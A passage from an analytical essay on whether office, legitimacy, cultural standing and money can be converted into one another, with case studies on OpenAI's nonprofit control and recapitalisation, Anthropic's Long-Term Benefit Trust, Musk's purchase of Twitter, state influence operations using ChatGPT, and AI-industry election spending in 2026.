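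The reputation Juan Carlos earned in 1981 lasted about three decades. An expensive hunting trip during a deep recession and a corruption case involving his son-in-law then damaged it, and he abdicated in 2014. Barber mentions him as one of the few monarchs who abdicated under popular pressure. He later paid more than €5 million in back taxes, and prosecutors closed their investigations into his finances without charging him. He lost much of his legitimacy because people believed he had profited from his position, though it would be too simple to say that he sold it.

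Legitimacy is therefore hard to count as part of a group's share. A hundred groups can each own 1% of a country's money, but if each had the loyalty of 1% of its people, none could govern. Weber wrote that when two leaders claim charismatic authority over the same people, only a contest can decide between them. Similarly, Davidson wrote that if people voted on how to use the stars, a minority could not "steal" the strategy of winning a majority.

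A group could count the income from its legitimacy as a resource, as long as other people kept accepting its right to that income. Property depends on acceptance as well as enforcement, and Weber noted that the legitimacy of property is closely connected with the legitimacy of the system of authority.

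## Institutional office and the OpenAI nonprofit

A charity has the right to choose the directors of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that the charity give up that right in exchange for shares, and in February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk offered to buy all the charity's assets. Attempts to put a price on an institutional office are rare. They matter here because an office counts towards a group's share of resources only if it has a price.

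### What the nonprofit held

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and the nonprofit's board governed both. Investors could not vote directors in or out, because the directors chose their own successors. The directors had a legal duty to the mission. OpenAI advised investors to think of their investment as something like a donation.

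The nonprofit also had a financial claim. OpenAI capped the returns of its first outside investors at 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. If an investor put in $10 million and their share of the profits came to $3 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

The claim on profits was close to a flexible resource because the charity could in principle have sold part of it and spent the proceeds on anything that served the mission. Control of the board was much less flexible, for the same reasons that a seat on a city council is.

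### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, announcing that he had not been consistently candid with them. The other two directors were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who resigned the same day.

Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal. The employees knew how to build and run the models. They also had money at stake, because investors had been preparing to buy some of their holdings at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

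Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it had invested more than $13 billion since 2019 and reportedly had a claim to about 49% of the profits, according to The Decoder. It also supplied the computers that ran OpenAI's models and had a licence to use the technology. On 20 November it offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. Other investors pressed for Altman's return, and some looked into suing.

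None of these groups could outvote the directors, but together they could leave the board in charge of a company with hardly any staff. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The directors lost even though they had the legal authority to remove Altman. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, though Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors' office also gave them some leverage in the negotiations, because nobody could replace them without their agreement. They obtained an investigation, a say in who succeeded them, and a board that did not include Altman until March 2024.

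The board's opponents made its power to appoint directors nearly useless by controlling what OpenAI needed to operate, though they never acquired that power themselves. Microsoft's money mattered mainly because Microsoft had already turned it into computers, a licence and a believable offer of jobs. Someone with $13 billion in cash but none of these could not have done the same over a weekend.

### Musk's offer

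Under its December 2024 plan, OpenAI would have turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have stopped overseeing the business and received shares in it, at a value set by independent financial advisers.

On 10 February 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.375 billion for all of the nonprofit's assets. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and by then owned a competitor, xAI. His lawyer argued that if OpenAI meant to become an ordinary company, the charity deserved fair payment for the control it would lose. The board unanimously rejected the offer four days later, and its chair, Bret Taylor, said OpenAI was not for sale.

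It is hard to know how serious the offer was. Musk was already suing OpenAI to stop the restructuring, and his lawyers told the court that he would withdraw the bid if the board abandoned its plan. OpenAI later countersued, calling the bid a sham.

Even a sincere bid would not have revealed the price of control. Musk's group was bidding for the office and the claim on future profits together, and nobody knew what the claim alone was worth because it had no market price. It is also unclear whether the total was generous. The bid was 62% of the $157 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in October 2024, and 32% of the $300 billion at which they valued it in a funding round the following March.

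The offer may still have affected the outcome, because attorneys general supervise charities and would have found it awkward to let one give up its assets for much less than a written offer. If so, Musk's bid raised the price OpenAI would have to pay for the office without getting him any closer to it.

### What the nonprofit kept and what it got

Two states had a say because OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and held charitable assets in California. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) notes that under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". The department hired the investment bank Moelis to examine the finances. The department credits pressure from the two attorneys general for OpenAI's decision, announced in May 2025, to leave the nonprofit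 in control after all.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed the recapitalisation, which restructured the company's ownership. The recapitalisation removed the caps on investors' profits, so the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, lost its claim to all profits above those caps. In exchange, the Foundation received 26% of the new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, a stake that OpenAI's *Our structure* values at about $130 billion. The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

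The exchange helps the Foundation if OpenAI does fairly well, because the Foundation now benefits from the first dollar of growth instead of waiting for investors to reach their caps. The exchange could cost the Foundation a great deal if OpenAI becomes so valuable that most of the profit would have been above the caps. The warrant makes up for some of that loss.

The $130 billion is 26% of $500 billion, the valuation at which OpenAI's employees had sold shares earlier that month. Those shares did not let their buyers choose the board, so the figure includes nothing for the value of control. Microsoft ended up with 27%, worth about $135 billion, and access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, as Fortune (2025) reported. Each percentage point was valued at $5 billion, whether or not its owner could appoint directors.

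The Foundation kept its office through a separate class of stock, Class N. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists the powers that go with it. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell its material assets or, except in acquisitions, create new shares that can vote on directors.

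The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also order the company to hold back a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

Both states required only limited separation between the Foundation, which appoints the company's directors, and those directors. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, and the Foundation had a year to ensure that a second of its directors did not sit on it either. At the start, the other seven of the Foundation's eight directors sat on both boards, including Altman, who therefore helped choose the board that employed him. California requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training in their duties to each.

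The Foundation may also give up its Class N stock if its board decides to. It must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to lose its sole right to appoint directors or to let control of the company pass to someone else. The agreement gives the attorney general no explicit veto at that point, but it reserves all of the attorney general's other legal powers. OpenAI could therefore revive the idea of buying out the Foundation's control, but the attorney general would have advance notice.

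### Lawsuits and a delayed listing

Musk's case reached a jury in the spring of 2026. He wanted the court to remove Altman and undo the conversion. Tabios (2026) put the sum at stake at $150 billion in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Because the ruling was about timing, it did not settle whether the restructuring was fair to the charity.

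OpenAI, by then valued at $852 billion, filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June but has since postponed the listing until 2027. If the Foundation still owned 26% at that valuation, its stake was worth about $220 billion.

Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy, two members of a coalition of more than fifty nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales, to examine the plan more closely. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), they pointed out that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still appoint the board. They regard this as a risk to investors, because the Foundation would control the company and has a duty to put its mission above the share price. They also reported that California's attorney general had confirmed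 an ongoing investigation into OpenAI.

### Whether money can replace control

Critics of the original plan thought the nonprofit should not give up control at any price. In *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter of April 2025, former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, asked the attorneys general to stop the plan. They argued that the nonprofit existed to guide how AGI is built, and that money for other good causes would not serve that purpose.

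OpenAI maintained that equity would serve the mission too. In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, its lawyers accused an earlier group of critics of serious misconceptions about the company's charitable focus. A journalist's account of the letter, *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, concluded that the company was most afraid of anything that would slow its fundraising. Bret Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, wrote that the equity stake gave the Foundation "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". He announced an initial commitment of $25 billion, far more than the old nonprofit could have spent, to health research and to protecting society against AI risks.

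Financiers usually price control as a premium, the amount a buyer pays above the market price of the shares for the power to run a company. Suppose a company has 100 shares trading at $10 each. A buyer who expects to make the company worth $1,300 by replacing its managers could pay up to $13 a share. A buyer who owns another business might pay more, because control would let it steer contracts to that business or close a competitor. Premiums of 20% to 40% are common in takeovers of public companies. At 30%, the premium for control of a $500 billion company would be $150 billion, more than the Foundation's entire stake was worth.

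But the premium depends only on what control is worth to the buyer. Suppose a buyer could earn an extra $50 billion by releasing a new model early, but doing so would add a 1% chance of an accident that costs the rest of the world $20 trillion. The expected cost to other people is $200 billion, but the buyer would still pay up to $50 billion for control because most of the damage would fall on others. A charity meant to benefit all of humanity would make a bad bargain at that price, unless it could do $200 billion worth of good with the money. An auction wouldn't help, because the highest bidder may well be whoever intends to take the most risk.

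Control protects the public only if the nonprofit would use it and the company would obey, so supporters of a sale need to argue that one or the other is unlikely. In the same example, if the nonprofit had only a 10% chance of stopping the release, its control would be worth $20 billion to the public, and selling it for $50 billion would look sensible.

The dispute is therefore largely about whether the nonprofit's power is effective in practice, and many critics doubt that it is. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that opposed giving the nonprofit a $100 billion stake, argues in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI has clearly functioned as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. After the recapitalisation, the group's co-president, Robert Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence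 that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Experts interviewed for CalMatters' *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* saw many ways the company could end up making the decisions.

Weissman's description fits the five days in 2023 well enough, since the board tried to impose its judgment and failed. Yet if control is an illusion, the charity would lose little by selling it. His objection is stronger against leaving the same people in charge of both organisations, since they could neglect the mission whether the Foundation held votes, money or both.

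The safety committee's power to halt a release may be harder to override than the power to dismiss a chief executive, because employees who would resign to save a popular boss might not resign over a three-month delay. But the Foundation now has a large financial interest in the company's growth, so each delay costs it more.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic separated control from wealth more completely. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a special class of shares, Class T, that lets five trustees elect first one of the company's five directors, then two, then three. Anthropic designed the Trust so that the trustees have no financial interest in the company, and they choose their own successors.

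By October 2026 the Trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats, but it was not using the majority this gave it. One of the four seats had been empty since May, as the pseudonymous loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaking ties.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November brought new rules. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, lets the Trust keep the right to elect and remove a majority of the board. It also creates a single Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own, with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither the Trust's share nor the Class F share pays its holder anything.

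The founders also own many ordinary shares, but they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the special share keeps them in control if they do. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. Those who bought shares in the listing therefore got a claim on Anthropic's profits but almost no say in who runs it. Amazon and Google mostly own non-voting shares.

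The Trust's majority depends on a seat it does not fully control. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on one by TechCrunch, explains that the board's nominating committee can reject the Trust's choice for one designated seat of the Trust's four, or block the Trust from removing that director without cause. The company's employees then decide by vote. If the founders fill three seats and the Trust fills three without dispute, the employees can decide who has the majority. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Dario's sister, sits on the nominating committee.

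Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders would largely run the company indefinitely and could overrule the Trust if the employees sided with them. He expected the Trust to take over once enough founders had left. The founders' special share disappears once their holding company has included fewer than three of the seven for 90 days. He also thought the trustees seemed better suited to governing a company than to judging AI safety. In late October they were a former head of the Federal Reserve, a national security expert, a physicist and a global health executive, with one seat vacant.

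Outsiders have struggled to determine how secure the Trust's powers are. Its designers explained in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change those powers without the trustees' consent. Three years later, loops presumed that a mechanism like this still existed but could not check because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement.

Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they would lose no money if a model were delayed. This protects them from one of the pressures on OpenAI's Foundation. But they have no engineers or computers of their own, so in a dispute like the one of November 2023 they would depend on the staff as much as OpenAI's board did. Anthropic's employees can decide one board seat by voting, whereas OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to overrule their directors.

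## Cultural position and the sale of Twitter

Elon Musk bought Twitter, a social network popular with politicians and journalists, for $44 billion in October 2022. In a 2025 argument with Tom Davidson, Jan Kulveit used Musk as an example of wealth doing little to protect a person from other people's ideas. They disagreed about whether people who stayed much richer than AI systems would keep their cultural position, the standing that lets a person or group shape what others believe and want.

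### Whether buyers decide what culture gets made

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepted that AI systems will probably produce most of what people read and watch. But he expected humans to do most of the buying, so producers would have to make what humans want. He tested this on an extreme case, an ideology that favours human extinction. Once the economy no longer needs human workers, a group that preached this would keep up with its competitors in production, but Davidson thought it would lose customers, because people have strong instincts against dying and would own enormous wealth.

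He also described a slower correction. Some AI products will exploit people's weaknesses, as he thinks TikTok already does. People who fall for them will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy the people who choose better and do well. He did not consider this argument conclusive.

Kulveit replied that Davidson was taking people's wants as given, as economists usually do. In his view, culture largely determines what people want, so whoever produces most of it also shapes what buyers ask for. His example was Twitter, which Musk had renamed X. Kulveit wrote that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan often influence right-wing discussion in the United States, and that their owners live mainly on the platform's payments for their posts. They influence what Musk thinks, although he is more than ten million times as rich.

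Kulveit added that Musk is often preoccupied with ideas that are bad for him, which is evidence against the hope that harmful ideas die out among successful people. Davidson answered that these ideas had generally reduced Musk's power, as Davidson's theory would predict, and that Musk was still exceptionally productive. He added that an idea that kept Musk on his phone all day would not spread.

Davidson's main reply was that humans will own the AI systems that produce culture, and so will control what shapes their own preferences, whereas the people behind those accounts work for themselves. Another participant, answering for Kulveit, asked why people already produce clickbait. Many owners would tell their AI to make money or gain influence by whatever means worked. Some would just hold shares in companies that compete to produce the most clickable material.

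The people who own these systems could give them different orders. But a company that told its AI to produce duller and healthier material would lose customers to its competitors, so the resulting culture might be one that no owner chose.

Davidson suggested that culture often changes radically because the older generation dies, and that this might stop happening. The same participant replied that old people's influence mostly fades well before they die, as they stop working and lose touch with the people who make culture. Many retired people are rich, so this is some evidence that wealth does not keep people culturally influential, but it is weak because many of them may have stopped trying to influence culture.

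### What $44 billion bought

Musk acquired Twitter's software, brand and user data, along with the right to decide how the software ranks posts, what moderators remove and whom the company bans. Within six months he had cut the staff from nearly 8,000 to about 1,500 and let many banned users return.

Twitter was worth buying because of its writers, its readers and their trust in the site, but these did not belong to the seller, and Musk could not make people post after he bought it. He restored Donald Trump's account in November 2022, but Trump had his own network, Truth Social, and posted on Twitter only once between then and August 2024. The American broadcaster NPR stopped posting in April 2023, after Twitter labelled it "state-affiliated media". Many advertisers also left, and in July 2023 Musk said that advertising revenue had roughly halved.

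The software that Musk bought was easy to copy. In March 2023 Twitter published much of the code that ranks posts, but a competitor who used it would still have needed an audience. Meta already had one when it launched a similar network, Threads, that July. About 100 million people joined within five days, largely because they could sign up with their existing Instagram accounts. A company with Meta's money and engineers but no Instagram would have had to attract those people individually.

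X still has a large audience. Before its stock market listing, SpaceX, which by 2026 owned X through Musk's AI company xAI, reported that X had about 550 million monthly users and 350 million posts a day (Manuel 2026, *SpaceX Files Its S-1*). In its last quarterly report before the sale, Twitter counted about 238 million daily users who could see advertisements. The user figures don't show whether use has grown, because one is monthly and the other is daily.

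Revenue has clearly fallen. X and xAI together took in $3.2 billion in 2025, according to Social Media Today, while Twitter took in about $4.4 billion from advertising alone in 2022. In the first quarter of 2026, X and xAI took in $818 million, which Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) puts at about a third less than Twitter alone made in an earlier quarter. Musk planned in 2022 to reach $12 billion from advertising and $10 billion from subscriptions by 2028, according to the blog of Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm. Fewer than 1% of users now pay for X Premium.

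If Musk bought Twitter to turn money into cultural influence and then into more money, the second step has gone badly so far. He may have had other aims. X gave xAI text for training its models and gave Musk a say in what hundreds of millions of people see, and neither benefit appears in advertising revenue. In March 2025 xAI bought X at a valuation of $33 billion after debts, but Musk controlled both companies, so the price is poor evidence of what an outsider would have paid.

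### Who ran the accounts

In November 2025 X began to show on each profile the country or region where the account seemed to be based. Users soon found that many popular accounts supporting Trump's MAGA movement were run from abroad. Fortune (2025) reported that NewsGuard, a firm that tracks misinformation, had identified several accounts whose owners posed as Americans but worked from Eastern Europe, Asia or Africa. These accounts were among the leading spreaders of some false stories, including one that Democrats had bribed the moderators of a presidential debate. One account with more than 580,000 followers gave its location as Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, but X placed it in Eastern Europe, according to UNB.

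DiResta wrote in *On the Internet No One Knows You're a "MAGA patriot" in Lagos* that nobody who knew how political junk content works was surprised when X's location feature showed that some political accounts were based outside the U.S. Axios' *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S* (2025) noted that the accounts' owners might be after X's payments to popular users. Some owners blamed errors in the data, and X staff admitted that the feature was unfinished.

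Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, compared 4,100 accounts that claimed to be in the United States but that X placed elsewhere with 4,100 that X placed where they said they were. All mentioned American politics in their profiles. The mismatched accounts did not lean further left or right than the others, but they had fewer followers on average and posted more misleading material, more scams and more about cryptocurrency. The researchers chose equal numbers of each kind, so the study doesn't show how common foreign accounts are. It suggests that the famous ones are not typical, and that money is at least as common a motive as politics.

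Once X revealed the locations, the mismatched accounts posted 13.1% less than they would have if they had followed the other group's trend. The drop was 29.2% for accounts in Africa and 24.4% for those in Asia. Chuai and colleagues found no clear change in Europe, where more of the owners may have been Americans who had moved there. Readers shared and replied to each post about as often as before. Many probably never saw the location, since X shows it on the profile page and not beside each post.

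These findings support part of Kulveit's example. People with little money can reach hundreds of thousands of Americans with just an account. But the location data doesn't show that they changed Musk's mind, and he may have liked their posts because he already agreed with them.

It is also unclear how much influence any one of these people has. Someone in Lagos who posts for money writes whatever American readers will share. If he stopped, somebody else would probably write much the same thing, so he makes little difference to American politics, even if accounts like his make a large difference together. Davidson could take this as support, because what gets written depends on readers' tastes.

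But X's payments also affect what people write, since they reward posts that get a strong reaction. Musk owned the platform and controlled those payments, yet by Kulveit's account the resulting posts influenced him too. The participant who answered for Kulveit expected much the same to happen to people who own AI.

### Experiments on the feed

A platform's owner can't make people post but can decide which posts they see first. Randomised experiments give some idea of how much influence that provides.

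The best-known experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, when academic researchers worked with Meta, which owns both platforms. The researchers recruited more than 20,000 users of each platform and, for three months, gave a randomly chosen group a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. The rest kept the usual feed, in which an algorithm selects and orders posts. People with the chronological feed used the platforms less and saw different political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. In a related experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users, cutting the content people saw from like-minded sources by about a third also had no measurable effect on attitudes.

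Switching off a feed algorithm may have no effect on users it has already influenced. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested this by studying the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three-quarters had previously used the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the study could measure the effect of switching in each direction. The researchers did not need X's cooperation because any user could choose between the feeds.

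Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on several questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime. About 25% called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with just under 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Across all questions on policy and current events, the average shift was 0.12 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the 50th to the 55th percentile. The algorithm did not change which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

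People who switched the algorithm off did not change their views. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm was about 20% more likely than the chronological feed to show a conservative post and only 3% more likely to show a liberal one. It showed activists more often and news organisations less than half as often. People who saw conservative activists began to follow them, so they would still see those activists' posts if they returned to the chronological feed.

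The effect is modest and came mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly changed. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also be unusual in ways the researchers could not measure. Still, a shift of a few points could matter in a close election if it also occurred among users outside the study.

During the 2024 campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues ran another experiment, this one without needing the platform owner's cooperation. They gave 1,256 X users a browser extension that reordered their feeds for ten days. Moving posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms up or down changed users' feelings about that party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The researchers could reorder feeds only for people who agreed to install the extension, whereas Musk can reorder everyone's feed without asking.

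The experiments show what control over ranking can do, but they don't show that Musk used it to move people to the right. Gauthier and colleagues point out that researchers had found that the feed algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016 already favoured right-wing content. Either way, Musk would lose his influence if people stopped opening the app, even though he would still own the ranking software.

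### Seven journalists who did not exist

People who can't afford a platform can try to fabricate a reputation on platforms that others own. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned the accounts behind two such campaigns, one from Iran and one from Russia.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered their articles on the conflict between the United States and Iran to online publications. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026, or about one a month for each invented journalist. Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, though one had nearly two million Facebook followers. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of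 social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies.

Comments were the easiest thing for the operators to produce, but they gained almost no influence from them. The articles did better because editors had accepted them, which gave an unknown writer some of the publication's standing. Even so, the articles often drew little reaction from readers, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026).

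The Russian operators put more work into appearing genuine. They ran a think tank called the Social Research Center under an invented leader, Mia Clark, and hired people in Latin America to do its research. OpenAI believes these employees did not know whom they were working for. The employees wrote most of the centre's original material themselves, while the operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

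One fake recording, released during protests in Bolivia in May 2026, seemed to feature a state water company employee claiming that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government publicly denied this. In Ecuador, the operators spread fake recordings of a Ukrainian consul insulting local people.

OpenAI rates the impact of these campaigns from 1 to 6, and few get more than a 2. It gave the Iranian campaign a 4 and the Russian one a 5. The ratings reflect how far a story spreads and who reacts to it, so they don't measure whether anybody changed their mind. A denial shows that officials were worried, but it may also have stopped people from believing the story.

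OpenAI found that campaigns that placed stories in established outlets seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts (NPR, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026). Ben Nimmo, who investigates such campaigns for the company, made a similar point in 2024, telling Michigan Public that AI helps operators write and translate more but doesn't solve their main problem of getting the material in front of people in a way that seems credible.

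### Why standing takes time to buy

Nimmo's observation fits an older theory from *The Forms of Capital* (1986), in which the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that people compete for cultural capital as well as money. Cultural capital includes objects such as books and paintings, as well as qualifications. The most important kind is part of the person, such as an educated taste or a command of the right way to speak. Nobody can buy this kind directly. A rich man can pay for a tutor, but he has to do the learning himself, just as he can't have someone else get a suntan for him.

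Objects are easier to buy, but Bourdieu noted that a person can own them without being able to use them. A collector can buy a painting and not know enough to appreciate it, and a factory owner who buys machines must learn to run them or hire people who know how. Musk's position at Twitter is similar, except that most of the people he needs are not employees. He can hire engineers, but if he hired the writers whom people come to read, readers would think of them differently.

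Bourdieu also thought that money lay behind the other forms of capital, but that it produced their particular effects only if people did not see its role. For example, a carefully chosen gift creates an obligation because the giver has spent time and attention on it. The same amount in cash would look like a payment, and the recipient would owe nothing further.

Twitter's blue tick lost its value as a mark of importance when Musk began selling it. The company used to give it free to well-known people and organisations after confirming who they were. Musk started charging $8 a month for it in November 2022, and in April 2023 he removed it from most people who had not paid. The novelist Stephen King still had one and told his followers that he had not bought it. Musk then said that he was paying for a few people's ticks himself. Subscribers still benefited from paying, because X ranked their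 posts higher.

Both campaigns that OpenAI exposed depended on concealment. An article that seemed to come from an independent journalist could persuade some readers who would have ignored the same article from an Iranian operator. Openly paid messages, such as political advertisements, avoid the risk of exposure but lack the credibility of a source that seems independent. Concealment also has a drawback that Bourdieu observed, which is that the better people hide the economic side of an exchange, the more they risk getting nothing back. Someone who gives a present can't sue for a favour in return, and the Russian operators could hardly publicise that they owned the think tank they had built.

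AI could shorten part of the process of building a reputation, because a system that has read most of what people have written on a subject does not need ten years of study to sound like an expert. But people still need time to find out whether its advice is good and decide whether to trust it. A group that copies a rival's method may therefore be years behind, however good its AI is, unless it can borrow the name of an institution that people already trust.

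Culture suits the strategy-stealing argument better than a crown or a seat in parliament does in that attention is divisible. A hundred groups could each have 1% of the time people spend reading. But a group can't save this year's attention for later, and the respect it earns may not last.

The Sackler family, whose company sold the opioid painkiller OxyContin, gave money to museums for decades, and several named galleries after them. As lawsuits drew attention to the source of the family's recent fortune, the Louvre removed the name in 2019 and the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York removed it from seven exhibition spaces in 2021. The museums had spent much of the money long before then.

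## Election spending by the AI industry in 2026

In December 2024 the writer L Rudolf L argued that once AI can replace human workers, money will buy results far more easily than it does now. The argument later became part of The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays about what happens to people whose labour has lost its value. If the argument is right, people who kept their money could buy the offices, legitimacy or audience they lacked.

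American elections are a good test of this because campaigns must report most of their spending and the results are public. In 2026, founders, employees and investors of AI companies spent tens of millions of dollars on congressional elections. AI had not replaced most workers by then, so these elections are only an early test.

### Why money might buy more

L Rudolf L starts from the claim that money is surprisingly bad at buying talent. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had much more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX is far ahead. A rich person who knows little about rockets can't easily tell which engineers are exceptional, and many of the best care more about the work than the salary. With AI, anyone with enough chips could run copies of an AI engineer already known to be good. The copies would cost less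 than a human and work on whatever their owner chose.

A reader objected that when labour becomes cheap, value moves to whatever is still scarce, such as chips, electricity or rare minerals. L Rudolf L replied that chip factories and power stations are capital too. This is a fair answer for scarce things that owners are free to sell, but not for those that money can't legally buy, such as votes. The Intelligence Curse partly allows for this by listing politics among the careers AI may affect least, since most people probably want a human to do the job and politicians set the rules.

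A campaign with plenty of money can already hire the best advertising people in the country. Cheaper or more talented staff will help it only to the extent that advertising changes votes.

### Two networks of donors

Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, launched in August 2025. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections, provided they don't coordinate their spending with candidates. The network wants light regulation and a single set of federal rules that would override state AI laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of Molly White's tracker, shows that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. The network's super PACs raised $80.8 million and spent $37.3 million on 50 races.

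Its main opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Citation Needed's *Public First* records a $20 million gift from Anthropic to the network's parent, Public First Action, a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Anthropic employees gave the super PACs about $3.2 million, including $1 million from Dario Amodei. Public First Action told Axios it had raised $80 million in total (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). By December its Democratic arm had spent $18.5 million on races, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, and its Republican arm had spent $7.9 million, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*.

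*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given the nonprofit millions of dollars on the condition that it doesn't spend the money on elections. Such a condition may have little effect because money is flexible. A gift that pays for the nonprofit's other work frees up other donations for campaigns.

Copying a political strategy was easy. Leading the Future modelled itself on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's political network, and the two share a strategist. Public First started within months to counter Leading the Future, and also has one arm for each party. But the copied strategies did not reliably produce influence, as some of the better-known contests show. The figures below are from Citation Needed and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

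| Contest | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.2 million against Alex Bores. Public First: $13.2 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $5.2 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the Republican primary | Marques won the nomination and lost in November |
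| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary. Guardrails Alliance, which wants more regulation: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout won the nomination and lost in November |

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced AI. In 2026 he ran for an open seat in Manhattan, where Democrats outnumber Republicans by more than six to one, so the Democratic primary in June effectively decided the winner.

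Tallies of Public First's spending on Bores range from roughly $13 million (NOTUS, *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*) to $15 million (Transformer). Including money from a group funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, AI-linked support for Bores came to about $18 million, more than twice what Leading the Future spent against him. But former mayor Michael Bloomberg also gave $10 million to a group supporting his former aide Micah Lasher (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026, *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat*). Outside groups spent over $39 million in all.

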